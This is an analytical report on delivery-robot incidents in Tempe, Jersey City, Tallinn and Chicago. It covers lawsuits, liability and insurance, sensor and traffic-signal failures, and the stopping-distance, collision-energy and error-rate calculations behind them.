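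Starship probably has other useful records. 404 Media also reports that two students took a Starship robot into their dormitory. The company told the police that the robot was idle and not filming, but it could still supply data showing vertical movement consistent with a ride in the lift. If an idle robot records that much, a working one probably records when its wheels reversed and whether a person commanded it. Such a log could help investigators establish what happened in the Perez case, which is the purpose of the robot flight recorder that Winfield and colleagues propose.

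Access to the data is a problem, though. 404 Media had earlier reported that university police were told to contact Starship immediately after any incident so that the company could "lead" the investigation. This puts Starship in charge of evidence about its own possible liability.

#### The lawsuit

Perez sued Starship in Maricopa County Superior Court for negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), she alleges that the robot's software and sensors were defective, that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground, and that it broke traffic law by failing to give way to a pedestrian.

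Arizona requires delivery companies to have someone who actively monitors each robot and can take control of it. Perez's complaint therefore also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. The lawyer Josh Kolsrud told reporters that companies must also insure each robot for at least $100,000.

Starship denies liability. Its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her own injuries and that some of her health problems predated the collision, according to Kurir's Serbian report, *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*.

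The two allegations against the operator imply different causes. If the operator steered the robot backwards, the cause is human error. If the operator only failed to stop it, the robot reversed on its own and a safeguard failed. The robot may have been unable to detect a person behind it, or it may have detected Perez and wrongly predicted her path. Nix observed that it stopped short of her the second time, which is some evidence that it could detect people behind it and had wrongly predicted her path the first time. But the operator could have stopped it, or it could have stopped there by chance.

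#### The incident and trial dates

The police report and the complaint both date the collision to 22 September 2023, and the CCTV footage runs from 8:13 to 8:17 a.m. The AI Incident Database lists the incident under 19 September 2024, the day 404 Media made the police report public.

Fox 10 Phoenix called the lawsuit new on 30 July 2026, but Cortright had reported on it by 17 July. The lawsuit was probably older than that, because coverage in July already included a trial date.

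Reports of the trial date also conflict. World Journal's *遭送餐機器人撞傷 亞利桑納州婦人提告*, citing the Arizona station 12News, reports that a jury trial is expected early next year. Mehr News' *روبات حمل مرسوله یک پیرزن را به زمین انداخت*, citing The Independent, specifies early 2027. Mail.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* puts the trial at the start of "next year, 2026", presumably a slip, because the coverage dates from July 2026. Kurir reports that the first hearing is in February. Early 2027 is the best-supported date, but it is unclear whether the February date is for the trial or an earlier hearing.

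### The cyclist in Jersey City

Conor Shannon, 32, was cycling home in Jersey City, New Jersey, at about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025. He says that an Avride robot delivering for Uber Eats darted in front of him into the bike lane on Varick Street. He went over the handlebars, landed on his head and neck, and lost consciousness. He had a concussion and a broken collarbone, which had not fully healed more than six months later, according to *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026), a Newsweek story that the Miami Herald republished.

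A witness, Sarah Ahern, supports his account. She says in News 12 New Jersey's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) that the robot pulled into the street directly into Shannon's path, and that it quickly blinked its eyes and tried to "turn and finish its delivery". She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it continued. 이 (2026), summarising American coverage for a South Korean newspaper, also cites a witness who was parking a car and saw Shannon and his bicycle in the air. This witness may have been Ahern.

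Shannon said that the robot attempted to flee, and News 12 called the crash a "hit-and-run", but the robot may simply have been following its route. Delivery robots keep going unless something triggers a stop, so it would have driven on if its software didn't register the collision or had no rule for ending a trip after one. The Starship robot in Tempe also left the scene. A rule that robots must stay put after any contact until a person has checked them would prevent a second blow, such as the one Perez feared.

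Avride claimed on its website that because of the robot's three layers of sensors, "collisions with people and obstacles are out of the question". It also said ultrasonic sensors stop the robot immediately when something unexpected appears in its path. After the crash, Avride said it was aware of the incident but couldn't comment on an active legal matter. It added that it programmed its fleet to follow traffic laws and safety regulations strictly. Uber did not answer Newsweek's requests for comment.

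The website's claim was too strong even without Shannon's crash, because a sensor that stops the robot for an object in its path can't prevent a collision if the robot stops in someone else's path. Another cyclist was already suing Avride over a collision in Austin, Texas, on 10 September 2024. He sought $250,000, alleging that a robot "negligently crossed" into his path. The company denied the allegations and said the cyclist's own negligence had contributed, according to Hoodline (2025).

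Shannon's lawyer, Adam Lederman, accuses Avride of "beta testing in the real world". He expects the company's documents to show that it needs data from public streets to make its robots safer, but he has not shown this. He also suggested this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone, but Perez's alleged spinal fracture happened two years earlier.

The available reports show that Shannon planned to sue, but not that he had filed a suit. News 12's headline on 11 May 2026 was that he "sues", but the article reported only that he had hired Lederman to do so. On 15 May Lederman said that he hadn't yet filed the suit but would "very soon". A week later his firm, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), announced that Shannon had hired Lederman "to pursue claims" against Uber and Avride. On 17 July Cortright still described Shannon as planning to sue.

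#### Speed and stopping distance

A hypothetical example shows how little time there is to react in a collision like this. A robot is about to cross a bike lane, and a parked van hides it from an approaching cyclist. The robot is moving at 2.2 metres per second, close to the 5 mph top speed of Avride's robots, and the cyclist at 5 metres per second, or about 11 mph. When they come into each other's view, the robot is 1 metre from the edge of the lane and the cyclist is 6 metres from the point where their paths cross. Apart from the robots' top speed, these numbers are invented, as are the reaction times and braking rates below.

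The distance needed to stop is the distance covered before braking starts plus the distance covered while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second, it travels 0.66 metres before braking and 1.21 metres while braking, or about 1.9 metres in total. It therefore stops 0.9 metres inside the lane, and if the lane is 1.5 metres wide, it blocks more than half of it.

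The cyclist takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so he needs about 9.2 metres to stop but has only 6. He travels 5 metres before he starts braking and hits the robot at about 4.4 metres per second.

In this example, the robot detects the cyclist, reacts faster than a person could, and brakes as hard as it can, but they still collide. Its mistake was approaching a hidden lane at full speed. At half that speed, it would have needed only 0.63 metres to stop and would not have entered the lane. Good prediction therefore has to allow for people the robot can't see yet.

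Published information about the Jersey City crash doesn't establish whether a parked vehicle blocked the robot's view. If the robot had a clear view of Shannon and drove out anyway, it probably misread the situation by misjudging his speed or path. A remote operator could also have sent it into the lane, though Avride says its robots don't need continuous oversight, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre. A sensor fault is also possible.

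The cause of Shannon's crash is less clear than the rules Avride's robots are supposed to follow. Before the crash, the company's spokeswoman said they must give way to pedestrians, bicycles, motorbikes and cars. To do that, a robot has to interpret the road correctly. A robot can also fail to obey a signal, as in the Tallinn crash described in the next section. In May 2026 an Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crosswalk against a stop signal and collided with a truck.

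### How hard a slow robot hits

Crash tests show that 60-kilogram robots travelling at 11 km/h can cause severe injuries, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options. Children are at the greatest risk because the robot is more likely to hit their head or torso directly. It is more likely to hit an adult in the legs, as Perez says happened to her.

Most delivery robots are lighter and slower than that. Policy Options puts the usual maximum at 45 kilograms and 7 km/h, and gives Starship's and Kiwibot's robots as examples. The difference is larger than it looks because a robot's energy of motion rises with the square of its speed:

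| Robot | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avride robot in Jersey City | 25 kg | 8 km/h | 62 joules |
| Typical upper limit | 45 kg | 7 km/h | 85 joules |
| Robot in the crash tests | 60 kg | 11 km/h | 280 joules |
| The same robot at 16 km/h | 60 kg | 16 km/h | 593 joules |

The test robot had more than three times the kinetic energy of a typical robot at the upper limit, so the results don't show that today's delivery robots cause severe injuries on impact. They are more relevant to future robots, which Policy Options expects to be faster and larger. Idaho and Florida already allow speeds of up to 16 km/h. At that speed, the test robot would have twice the energy it had in the tests.

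Even a light blow from a robot can seriously hurt someone by knocking them over. When a 70-kilogram adult falls and their centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than six times the kinetic energy of a typical delivery robot. For someone of Perez's age, hitting the ground could easily be worse than the robot's blow. The "extremely low speed" Starship cited is therefore little indication of how badly she was hurt.

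In Shannon's case, most of the energy came from the cyclist. In the worked example, if he and his bicycle weigh 90 kilograms, they still have about 855 joules when they reach the robot. A lower speed limit for robots wouldn't reduce that energy, although it could help a robot stop before it enters a bike lane.

Kinetic energy is also a poor measure of the K5's danger to the toddler's foot. A 300-pound robot's weight can crush a foot even when the robot is barely moving. Covers that keep feet away from the wheels would address that danger more directly than a lower top speed.

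### Counting near misses

Three collisions are too few to show how often robots endanger people. Near misses are more common than injuries, so researchers can study them without waiting years for enough accidents. One method is to film a crossing point and time the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian steps onto a patch of pavement half a second after a robot leaves it, a small delay by the robot could have caused a collision. The number of near misses counted depends on how short a gap the researchers treat as dangerous.

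A 2021 field study at Northern Arizona University recorded 40 dangerous near misses and 60 moderate-risk interactions between pedestrians and delivery robots in five days, according to Policy Options. The robots were at fault in most cases.

These numbers make it hard to accept that collisions are "out of the question", but they don't give the risk per delivery or the number of near misses for each injury. If the robots made 400 trips a day, there was one dangerous near miss for every 50 trips, but if they made 4,000, it was one for every 500. The rate could be quite different on a city street, because a campus has dense crowds at the end of classes and many pedestrians who see the robots every day. A count of near misses also leaves out other problems, such as robots that block the pavement for wheelchair users.

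A robot can show warning signs without nearly hitting anyone. In the CCTV recording from Tempe, the robot first reversed suddenly minutes before it hit Perez. Nobody was behind it at the time of that first reversal, so a study that timed gaps between robots and pedestrians would not have recorded it.

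## The delivery robot that crossed on red in Tallinn, 2026

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a Starship robot on a delivery for the Estonian company Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked hard but still hit it, and several standing passengers fell. Starship has described what its software probably got wrong, whereas it remains unclear what the robots detected in the Tempe and Jersey City incidents.

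The crossing is at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets, according to *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, an early report from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), the city's bus company, told ERR that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. According to *Incidentas Estijoje*, a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt, they also confirmed that the light was red. This difference between the reports matters little because Starship accepts that the robot misread the signal.

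It was dark and rush hour, passengers were standing on the bus, and the driver had little time to react. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said he didn't know whether the driver could tell at once if the object in front of him was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. He also said a more sudden stop would have had much worse consequences, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*.

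TLT put the number of injured passengers at "up to nine", but some retellings dropped the "up to". The Russian-language *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026) reports that nine people fell and were injured, and the Ukrainian outlet TSN gives the number as at least nine. Nobody said yes when the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, though a passenger later complained to TLT about their health. People can notice an injury hours after a fall, so the lack of requests for an ambulance doesn't show that everyone was unhurt, but the reports don't describe any particular injury.

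The people who were hurt fell because a driver had to brake for something that could have been a person. The robot never touched them, so its weight and speed, which matter when a robot hits a pedestrian, had almost nothing to do with their falls.

### What Starship said went wrong

Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, gave several reasons for the error, according to *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó* in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. It was dark, and a lit advertisement stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals were in line, which made them harder to tell apart. He also said the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching it.

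These reasons are plausible, given how robots generally read traffic lights. The steps below are common ones, not a description of Starship's software, and the numbers are invented.

The software first has to find the right light. It can use a map that records where each signal stands, together with the robot's estimated position and heading, to work out where the signal should appear in the camera image. It then searches a small box around that spot. The size of the lamp in the image is:

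width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of lamp ÷ distance

In a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, a lamp 20 centimetres wide and 15 metres away appears about 8.5 pixels wide. A one-degree error in the robot's estimated heading puts the lamp about 11 pixels from its predicted position. The search box therefore has to be much larger than the lamp, and it may include other lights.

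A vehicle signal behind or beside the pedestrian signal can easily fall inside the box. The software can tell them apart by shape, since a pedestrian signal usually shows a figure and a vehicle signal a disc or an arrow. But a figure only eight pixels wide has very little detail, and glare at night blurs it further. Choosing the wrong signal matters because a vehicle light can be green while the pedestrian light next to it is red, for example when drivers are turning.

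The software then reads the colour. A camera records how much red, green and blue light reaches each pixel. At night, an exposure long enough to show the road can overload the pixels around a lamp, so that a red light looks white with a thin red rim. A bright advertisement may cause the camera to darken the whole image, which makes the lamp look fainter. The advertisement may also put a patch of green where the software expects a green light.

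Checking several images in a row helps when a reading flickers, but not much with a fixed advertisement, because thirty images of the same scene are likely to contain the same error.

### How an empty road can make a red light look green

A robot can combine its reading of the signal with what it detects on the road. Suppose it arrives at crossings at night 800 times on red and 200 times on green. Its software correctly reports green on 98% of the green arrivals and wrongly reports green on 1% of the red ones. That makes 196 correct reports of green and 8 false ones, so a report of green is wrong about 3.9% of the time. A robot that crosses only when this risk is below 1% would wait.

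Now suppose the road looks empty on 90% of arrivals when the light is green, because cars have to stop, and on 20% of arrivals when it is red. Among arrivals with a green report and a road that looks empty, the light is actually green in about 176 and red in 1.6. The risk of error falls to 0.9%, so the robot crosses.

This use of traffic is reasonable if the error rates are right for the junction. At a corner where an advertisement makes the software report green on half of the red arrivals, it would make 400 false reports instead of 8. The road would look empty during 80 of those reports, so about 31% of the robot's decisions to cross would be wrong. The software would still calculate a risk of 0.9% because it would be using error rates from ordinary junctions.

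The road also has to stay clear until the robot is across. A robot moving at 6 km/h takes six seconds to cross a road ten metres wide, and a bus at 40 km/h covers about 67 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect vehicles at least that far away, including any about to turn into its path. Aaviksoo's remark that no vehicles were approaching doesn't establish where the bus was when the robot set off. It may have been too far away or hidden, or the software may have missed it.

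A robot might also detect a vehicle and carry on because it has a green light, as happened in 2017 when a Starship robot and a car collided on a crossing on Nõmme tee in Tallinn. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, Starship's Allan Martinson said that the robot had detected the car but kept going because it had right of way. He said the company had taught its robots not to cross in other situations.

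If the 2026 software still worked like that, the traffic check was a poor backup for the signal check. A robot that mistakes red for green also wrongly assigns itself right of way, so it gives less attention to an approaching vehicle exactly when it needs to stop for one. A safer rule is to stop for any vehicle that isn't clearly slowing down, whatever the light shows. Robots would then wait longer at crossings, even when drivers meant to let them pass.

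### A broken sensor or a wrong reading?

El Cronista's Spanish article adds that the robot's "sensibilidad lumínica", or light sensitivity, did not work properly. El Cronista changed this to "light sensor" in a later English version. A light sensor that stops working is a hardware fault, whereas poor light sensitivity could mean that a working camera had the wrong exposure settings, or that the software badly handled a dark scene with bright lights.

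Aaviksoo's interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, supports the second meaning. He says the improvements will be "peaasjalikult tarkvarapõhised" (mainly software-based) and doesn't mention a broken sensor, though "mainly" doesn't rule out some hardware changes. He doesn't mention the darkness or the advertisement either, so the interview can't be the source of the remark about light sensitivity, and El Cronista doesn't give his original words.

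The wording changed further as the story spread. TSN, retelling an article from the American site Futurism, wrote that overly bright billboards and traffic lights had confused the robot's sensors and cameras. This seems to describe interference from glare, not necessarily broken equipment.

The robot therefore most likely misread the situation. Nothing in Starship's account suggests that a remote operator sent it into the road, and it could recognise traffic lights, since Starship says its robots had passed this junction thousands of times. It would presumably have waited if it had read the situation correctly. But this explanation relies on Starship's own account, which Aaviksoo gave before the company had finished its internal investigation. Starship also has a reason to stress the unusual surroundings, because they make the crash look like an exception. The robot's camera images and its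 log of signal readings could show whether it misread the situation.

### One failure in 4,000 passes

Aaviksoo said Starship's robots had successfully passed this junction more than 4,000 times, the German news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung (2026). He also said they had made 11 million autonomous deliveries and travelled 24 million kilometres, and that such incidents were rare.

One failure in about 4,000 passes gives an estimated error rate of 1 in 4,000, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single event. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700. A robot with the lowest rate in that range would have a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in 4,000 passes, while one with the highest rate would have a 2.5% chance of failing at most once.

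The fleet is large enough for even small rates to matter. In December 2025 Starship had 2,700 robots, which made 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). Multiplying that by the estimated error rates gives:

| Error rate per crossing | Errors per day in 100,000 crossings |
|---|---|
| 1 in 160,000 | 0.6 |
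| 1 in 4,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 700 | 143 |

The error at this junction doesn't show that Starship's robots wrongly enter 25 roads a day, since people are looking at the junction only because a robot failed there. Starship had data on about 200 million crossings by December 2025, equivalent to 4,000 passes at each of 50,000 junctions. If the robots had made only one error in all those crossings, someone who looked only at the junction where it happened would still calculate a rate of 1 in 4,000. The true rate would be 1 in 200 million, or one error every five and a half years at 100,000 crossings a day.

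The daily total also includes many crossings that have no signals to misread. If only a tenth had lights, the estimate of 25 errors a day would fall to 2.5. The total is only a rough figure. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported in 2022 that a Starship spokesperson had told the BBC the robots made more than 140,000 crossings a day, which is higher than the figure from three years later.

Errors are probably more common than crashes. A robot that crosses on red when no vehicle is near reaches the other side safely, and the company may well count that as a successful pass. If one wrong crossing in 50 met a vehicle, one crash would imply about 50 wrong crossings. The 4,000 passes also include an unknown number in daylight, when the advertisement would have been less of a problem. If only a quarter of the passes were after dark, the estimate for this junction at night would be 1 in 1,000.

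The confidence interval also assumes that each pass is independent, but robots that run the same software and pass the same advertisement on the same evening are likely to make the same mistake. Errors would then be concentrated at a few difficult junctions. The fleet's average would be a poor guide to the risk at any one crossing, but fixing or avoiding those few junctions could remove much of the danger. The most useful figure would be how often robots enter signalled crossings on red, whether or not anything hits them. Starship could estimate this by having people check a random sample of recorded crossings.

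### Did the robot leave the scene?

Novikov told ERR's Russian-language television channel that the robot had driven away after the collision and was at fault in any case. TLT added that leaving the scene of a crash without meeting the legal duties of those involved could be an offence.

Aaviksoo disputed this. He told ERR News that after the crash the robot contacted Starship's back-office team, whose task was to move it off the road to safety, and then waited by the kerb. It stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. El Cronista instead reports that the robot waited ten minutes before contacting the team. The ERR version makes more sense because it explains how the robot got out of the traffic.

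The two accounts are partly compatible. Witnesses could have seen the robot drive off after the impact without realising that it stopped at the kerb. The bus also left, after its driver called TLT's control centre and they agreed to continue the route because the damage was minor, nobody had asked for an ambulance and a stationary bus could have blocked traffic. Aaviksoo said the bus's departure and the absence of police or rescue vehicles had made the situation look clear to Starship.

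Estonian rules require a robot's operator or user to make sure that it stops after a crash and poses no further danger, according to Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at the Transport Administration. The operator must also notify the emergency services if it can tell, for instance through a camera, that someone is hurt. A robot's cameras may well show a person lying on the road but are unlikely to show passengers on the floor of a bus. Starship's team could therefore have missed the injuries even if it ignored nothing on its screens, though it would have learned more by calling TLT.

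### What remote operators can and can't catch

When the service was new, each Starship robot had a person in the control centre who could see how it was moving, according to an Estonian-language note by NJORD Law Firm. By 2026 this was no longer the case, and Aaviksoo said that constantly monitoring several thousand robots around the world was neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. That position is hard to reconcile with Arizona's monitoring rule.

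Operators could still help with difficult signals without constantly watching every robot. If the software requested help at 1% of the fleet's 100,000 daily crossings, and each request took 30 seconds, operators would spend a little over eight hours a day in total on requests. Getting the robot to request help when it needs it is harder. In Tallinn it contacted the office after the crash, and if software misreads a signal with high confidence, nothing triggers a request beforehand.

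Starship took its robots off routes through the junction during its investigation and promised software updates. Aaviksoo said the company already knew what to improve, but not in enough detail to judge whether the changes would work. One possible change is to let a robot cross only after its camera has recorded the signal turning from red to green. A steadily lit advertisement could not produce that sequence, though an animated one might. A robot that arrived on green would have to wait for the next green.

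Traffic lights could also transmit their current colour to the robot, so that darkness and advertisements would not affect its reading. Starship told the BBC in 2022 that its robots could communicate with traffic lights in some places, so nobody had to press the button for them. Cities would have to fit the equipment, and robots would still need their cameras at lights without it.

Starship said it would share the results of its investigation with the public and the police, and TLT filed a police report. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists press reports up to 8 November 2026 but no regulator or court documents.

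Official statistics may undercount crashes like this one. In the week of the collision, Pashkevich said that the Transport Administration's accident system had no record of anyone being hurt in a crash involving a delivery robot, but that people may not have reported some cases to the police. There had been crashes without injuries. In April 2020 a robot drove into the wheel of a Tallinn bus that was turning right, according to Postimees. The driver said the robot had been waiting on the pavement and set off when a third of the bus had gone past. In late 2022 a car hit a Starship robot on a crossing and dragged it 20 metres, Delfi's Russian edition reported.

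### Who pays for the injuries

Lauri Potsepp, a board member of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau, explained that a bus driver is liable for harm the bus causes to others regardless of fault. A passenger who falls when the bus brakes can therefore claim from the bus's motor insurer, whoever caused the accident, without having to prove what went wrong in the robot's software. The claim can include damaged belongings, such as clothes or a phone.

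The insurer pays first and then establishes who caused the crash. If the robot or its operator did, the insurer may seek reimbursement from the robot's owner. For example, if a passenger had €1,500 in medical costs and a broken phone worth €500, the bus's insurer would pay the €2,000 and could then try to recover it. The passenger would not have to wait for that dispute to be resolved. Perez, by contrast, has to prove negligence or a defect in court.

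Starship says its robot was driving itself when it entered the crossing, so there may be no individual driver to blame. Responsibility is simpler when a person is driving remotely. In July 2026 a remotely driven taxi crashed in Tallinn while its operator was about 15 kilometres away. Estonian law treats that operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*.

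Who owns the robot matters to the insurer. El Cronista reports that it belongs to Bolt, while The Machine Record describes it as a Bolt delivery robot that Starship operated. If Bolt is the owner, the insurer could claim first against a company that neither wrote the software nor moved the robot to the kerb.

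## Delivery robots that broke bus shelters and blocked wheelchair users

Delivery robots from two rival Los Angeles companies drove through the glass of Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. Neither crash hurt anyone. A Serve Robotics robot named Nasir hit a shelter at Grand and Racine avenues on Sunday 22 March, and a Coco Robotics robot hit one near North Avenue and Larrabee Street on Tuesday 24 March.

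Each robot shattered a glass panel. Serve agreed to pay for the panel its robot broke, according to CBS News, and Coco accepted "full responsibility for the cost of repair" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town*. Serve also said its team quickly cleaned up, but Landymore reports in *Delivery Robot Allegedly Smashes Through Bus Stop Window* that the person who posted a video of the aftermath disputed this. That person said a Serve employee collected the robot but left the glass, and a worker from JCDecaux, an advertising company that operates bus shelters, swept it up later.

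The reported times of the two crashes conflict. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives about 4 p.m. for the first and about 8:30 a.m. for the second. But the businessman whose security camera filmed the first crash told reporters it happened in the morning, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, and CBS News reported that the second happened just before 4 p.m. The GRASP Lab article probably swapped the times. It also reports cloudy conditions for both crashes, which matters because Coco partly blamed the light.

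### Why glass is hard to detect

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the glass was difficult to see in the robot's video and that three internal sensors failed at the same moment. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, blamed "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment". He said that dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that a remote operator decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

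A laser scanner measures distance by timing a pulse of light that bounces back. A pane of clear glass reflects about 8% of the light, 4% at each surface. It reflects like a mirror, so the reflection misses the scanner unless the beam meets the pane almost head-on. The other 92% passes through, bounces off whatever is behind the shelter and crosses the pane again on the way back. A wall behind the glass therefore returns about 85% of the light it would without the glass (0.92 × 0.92), and the scanner measures the distance to the wall.

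Clean glass is also hard to detect with cameras. Software can estimate depth by finding the same detail in pictures from two cameras, but a clean pane has no visible detail, so the software matches the bricks behind it. Dirt helps both kinds of sensor because it scatters light in all directions. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, said the dirt and snow that shelters collect in winter make the glass easier to detect, but rain can make it transparent again.

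Kashani compared Serve's design to Swiss cheese, a model that accident investigators also use, and called a triple failure unusual. How unusual it is depends on whether the sensors fail for different reasons. If each sensor independently missed a pane once in 100 times, all three would miss it once in a million, but if a clean pane made all three fail in the same way, they would miss it together about once in 100. Sound bounces off glass, so an ultrasonic sensor would be a better backup than another camera. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing one for this purpose.

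The glass explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It comes from the companies' own reviews, and when asked about the cause, Kumar said it was "hard to know" but guessed that the changing light was responsible. The glass would explain why the Serve robot failed to stop, but not why it turned. Video shows it driving almost halfway past the shelter before veering into it, according to Popular Science. Perhaps the planner was avoiding something else and selected the gap between the posts because it looked open.

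Coco's crash counts as human error if Hansen is right, since a person commanded the movement. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person always monitors a Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. But the operator may not have seen the glass any better than the software could, because glass that a camera barely records is also hard to see on a screen. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility".

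The three sensors on Serve's robot probably worked but didn't register the pane. Kashani's word "failed" could mean that they broke, but three sensors rarely break at once, and the robot drove away afterwards. His remarks imply that the sensors usually detect shelter glass, in which case the robot misread the situation. If none of them could ever detect a clean pane, the cause is that the robot had no way to sense the glass.

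Serve responded by slowing its robots near bus shelters. This works even if a robot can't detect the glass, because it only has to register that a shelter is close. A robot at half speed hits with a quarter of the energy and may not break the pane.

### Two people who needed the space

In October 2019 a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair reported that a Starship robot had partly blocked a kerb ramp as she crossed a road. The university paused its tests of the robots after she tweeted about it, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). A partly blocked ramp can leave too little room for a wheelchair, forcing its user to stay in the road with the traffic. Axios' one-sentence account doesn't include Starship's version or the reason the robot was blocking the ramp.

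In September 2025 a Serve robot stopped in front of a mobility-scooter user on a pavement in West Hollywood, California. According to Failure First, a research blog about robot failures, the robot didn't move, the pavement was too narrow to get around it and the kerb was too high to drive off. A video of the incident had more than 20 million views.

The blog refers to a woman in a motorised wheelchair in one place and a mobility-scooter user in another. A CBS headline listed by the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a man with cerebral palsy and calls the event a collision. CBS is probably right about the person, since according to its headline he voiced his concerns. The robot may have both blocked and hit him, for instance by stopping abruptly in front of his moving scooter.

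Failure First includes no statement from Serve about the case. Two months later, Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians and can't exceed 5 mph, and that the companies review all evidence, including video, when someone reports a safety problem (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). A low speed would not have helped someone blocked by a stationary robot.

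According to the blog, a standard American pavement is 5 feet wide, a motorised wheelchair about 3 feet and a Serve robot about 2 feet. A wheelchair and a robot side by side therefore fill the pavement, so a single lamp post or bin makes passing impossible.

### When stopping does harm

Robots usually stop when they are uncertain, because a stationary robot can't drive into anyone and stopping gives a remote operator time to look. An Avride spokesperson, quoted in PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots — now from Grubhub — will start taking orders* (2026), said that in most cases the company's robots "will simply stop and wait if someone approaches or interferes" and carry on once the interaction has ended.

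The rule works if the other person can walk around the robot. Most people can, and often do so without thinking, which hides the problem. Josh Robertson, a Chicago father, told CBS News that his family "instinctively got out of its way" when a robot came towards them. A wheelchair user may have no way around, and if she and the robot each wait for the other to leave, neither moves. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, saw what he called a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

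Stopping can also be the wrong response when nobody is in front of the robot, so where it stops needs as much planning as its route. Landymore describes a Coco robot in Miami that malfunctioned and stopped on a railway line, where a train destroyed it.

The law doesn't settle what a robot should do in a stand-off. Pennsylvania now requires delivery robots to yield the right of way to people and cyclists. A robot that stands still on a kerb ramp yields in the sense that it lets a wheelchair user go first, but it also blocks her way.

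### What giving way would require

A robot might be waiting on a kerb ramp as a wheelchair user crosses the road towards it. The constant-velocity prediction described earlier works while she is moving. When she stops in front of the robot, her velocity is zero, so the software predicts that she will stay there and the robot keeps waiting.

To give way, the robot would have to infer that the wheelchair user stopped because of it and would move on if it backed off. It could infer this from the fact that she is facing the ramp, that her wheelchair can't climb a kerb, and that people don't usually choose to wait in a road. But her position and speed alone don't distinguish her from someone taking a photograph, or from a protester. In October 2026 police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor, for blocking an Uber Eats robot. She said that she had been disrupting the robots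 for months because they displace human delivery workers. Backing away, which would have let the wheelchair user off the road, would have helped Marvin to stop the delivery.

These cases don't quite fit the description of a misread goal, though they come closer than any covered so far because the two women wanted different things. A robot following a rule to stop for anybody who comes near doesn't need to estimate what they want, and nothing in the accounts from Pittsburgh or West Hollywood shows that the robots did.

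Applying the four questions gives a different answer, as far as the evidence allows. Suppose that the parts worked, nobody was steering, and the robot could detect a person in a wheelchair. If it stopped for any person ahead, correctly reading the woman's goal would not have changed what it did, and the failure should be classified as a poor proxy goal. In that case, the designer used "avoid contact" in place of "don't endanger or obstruct people", and the robot met that target by standing still. If the software could make room for people it recognised as waiting, but failed to recognise that she was, the robot misread her goal. If a part had broken down, either case would be a hardware fault.

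The most likely remedies don't require the robot to guess what anyone wants. A robot could wait beside kerb ramps instead of on them, using a map of them. It could also back up whenever somebody has stood close in front of it for several seconds, but protesters could then push it back along a whole street, and the robot that knocked down Trudy Perez in Tempe was reversing. An operator could check the rear camera before the robot reversed, if the robot called for help while the person was still waiting.

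### The complaints from Chicago

Chicago has the largest collection of complaints about obstruction. Its council approved a trial of delivery robots in July 2022, which the City of Chicago (2022) said would be small-scale and last two years. The transport commissioner wanted to learn whether the robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Coco started in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025, and by May 2026 they had about 100 robots in the city.

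Robertson started a petition to pause the trial until the city publishes its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. The form has a field for describing incidents. Figures from Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), the campaign's own page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show how it grew. All of them are minimums:

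| Date | Signatures | Entries in the incident field |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | 2,350 | 350 |
| 17 February 2026 | 3,600 | 900 |
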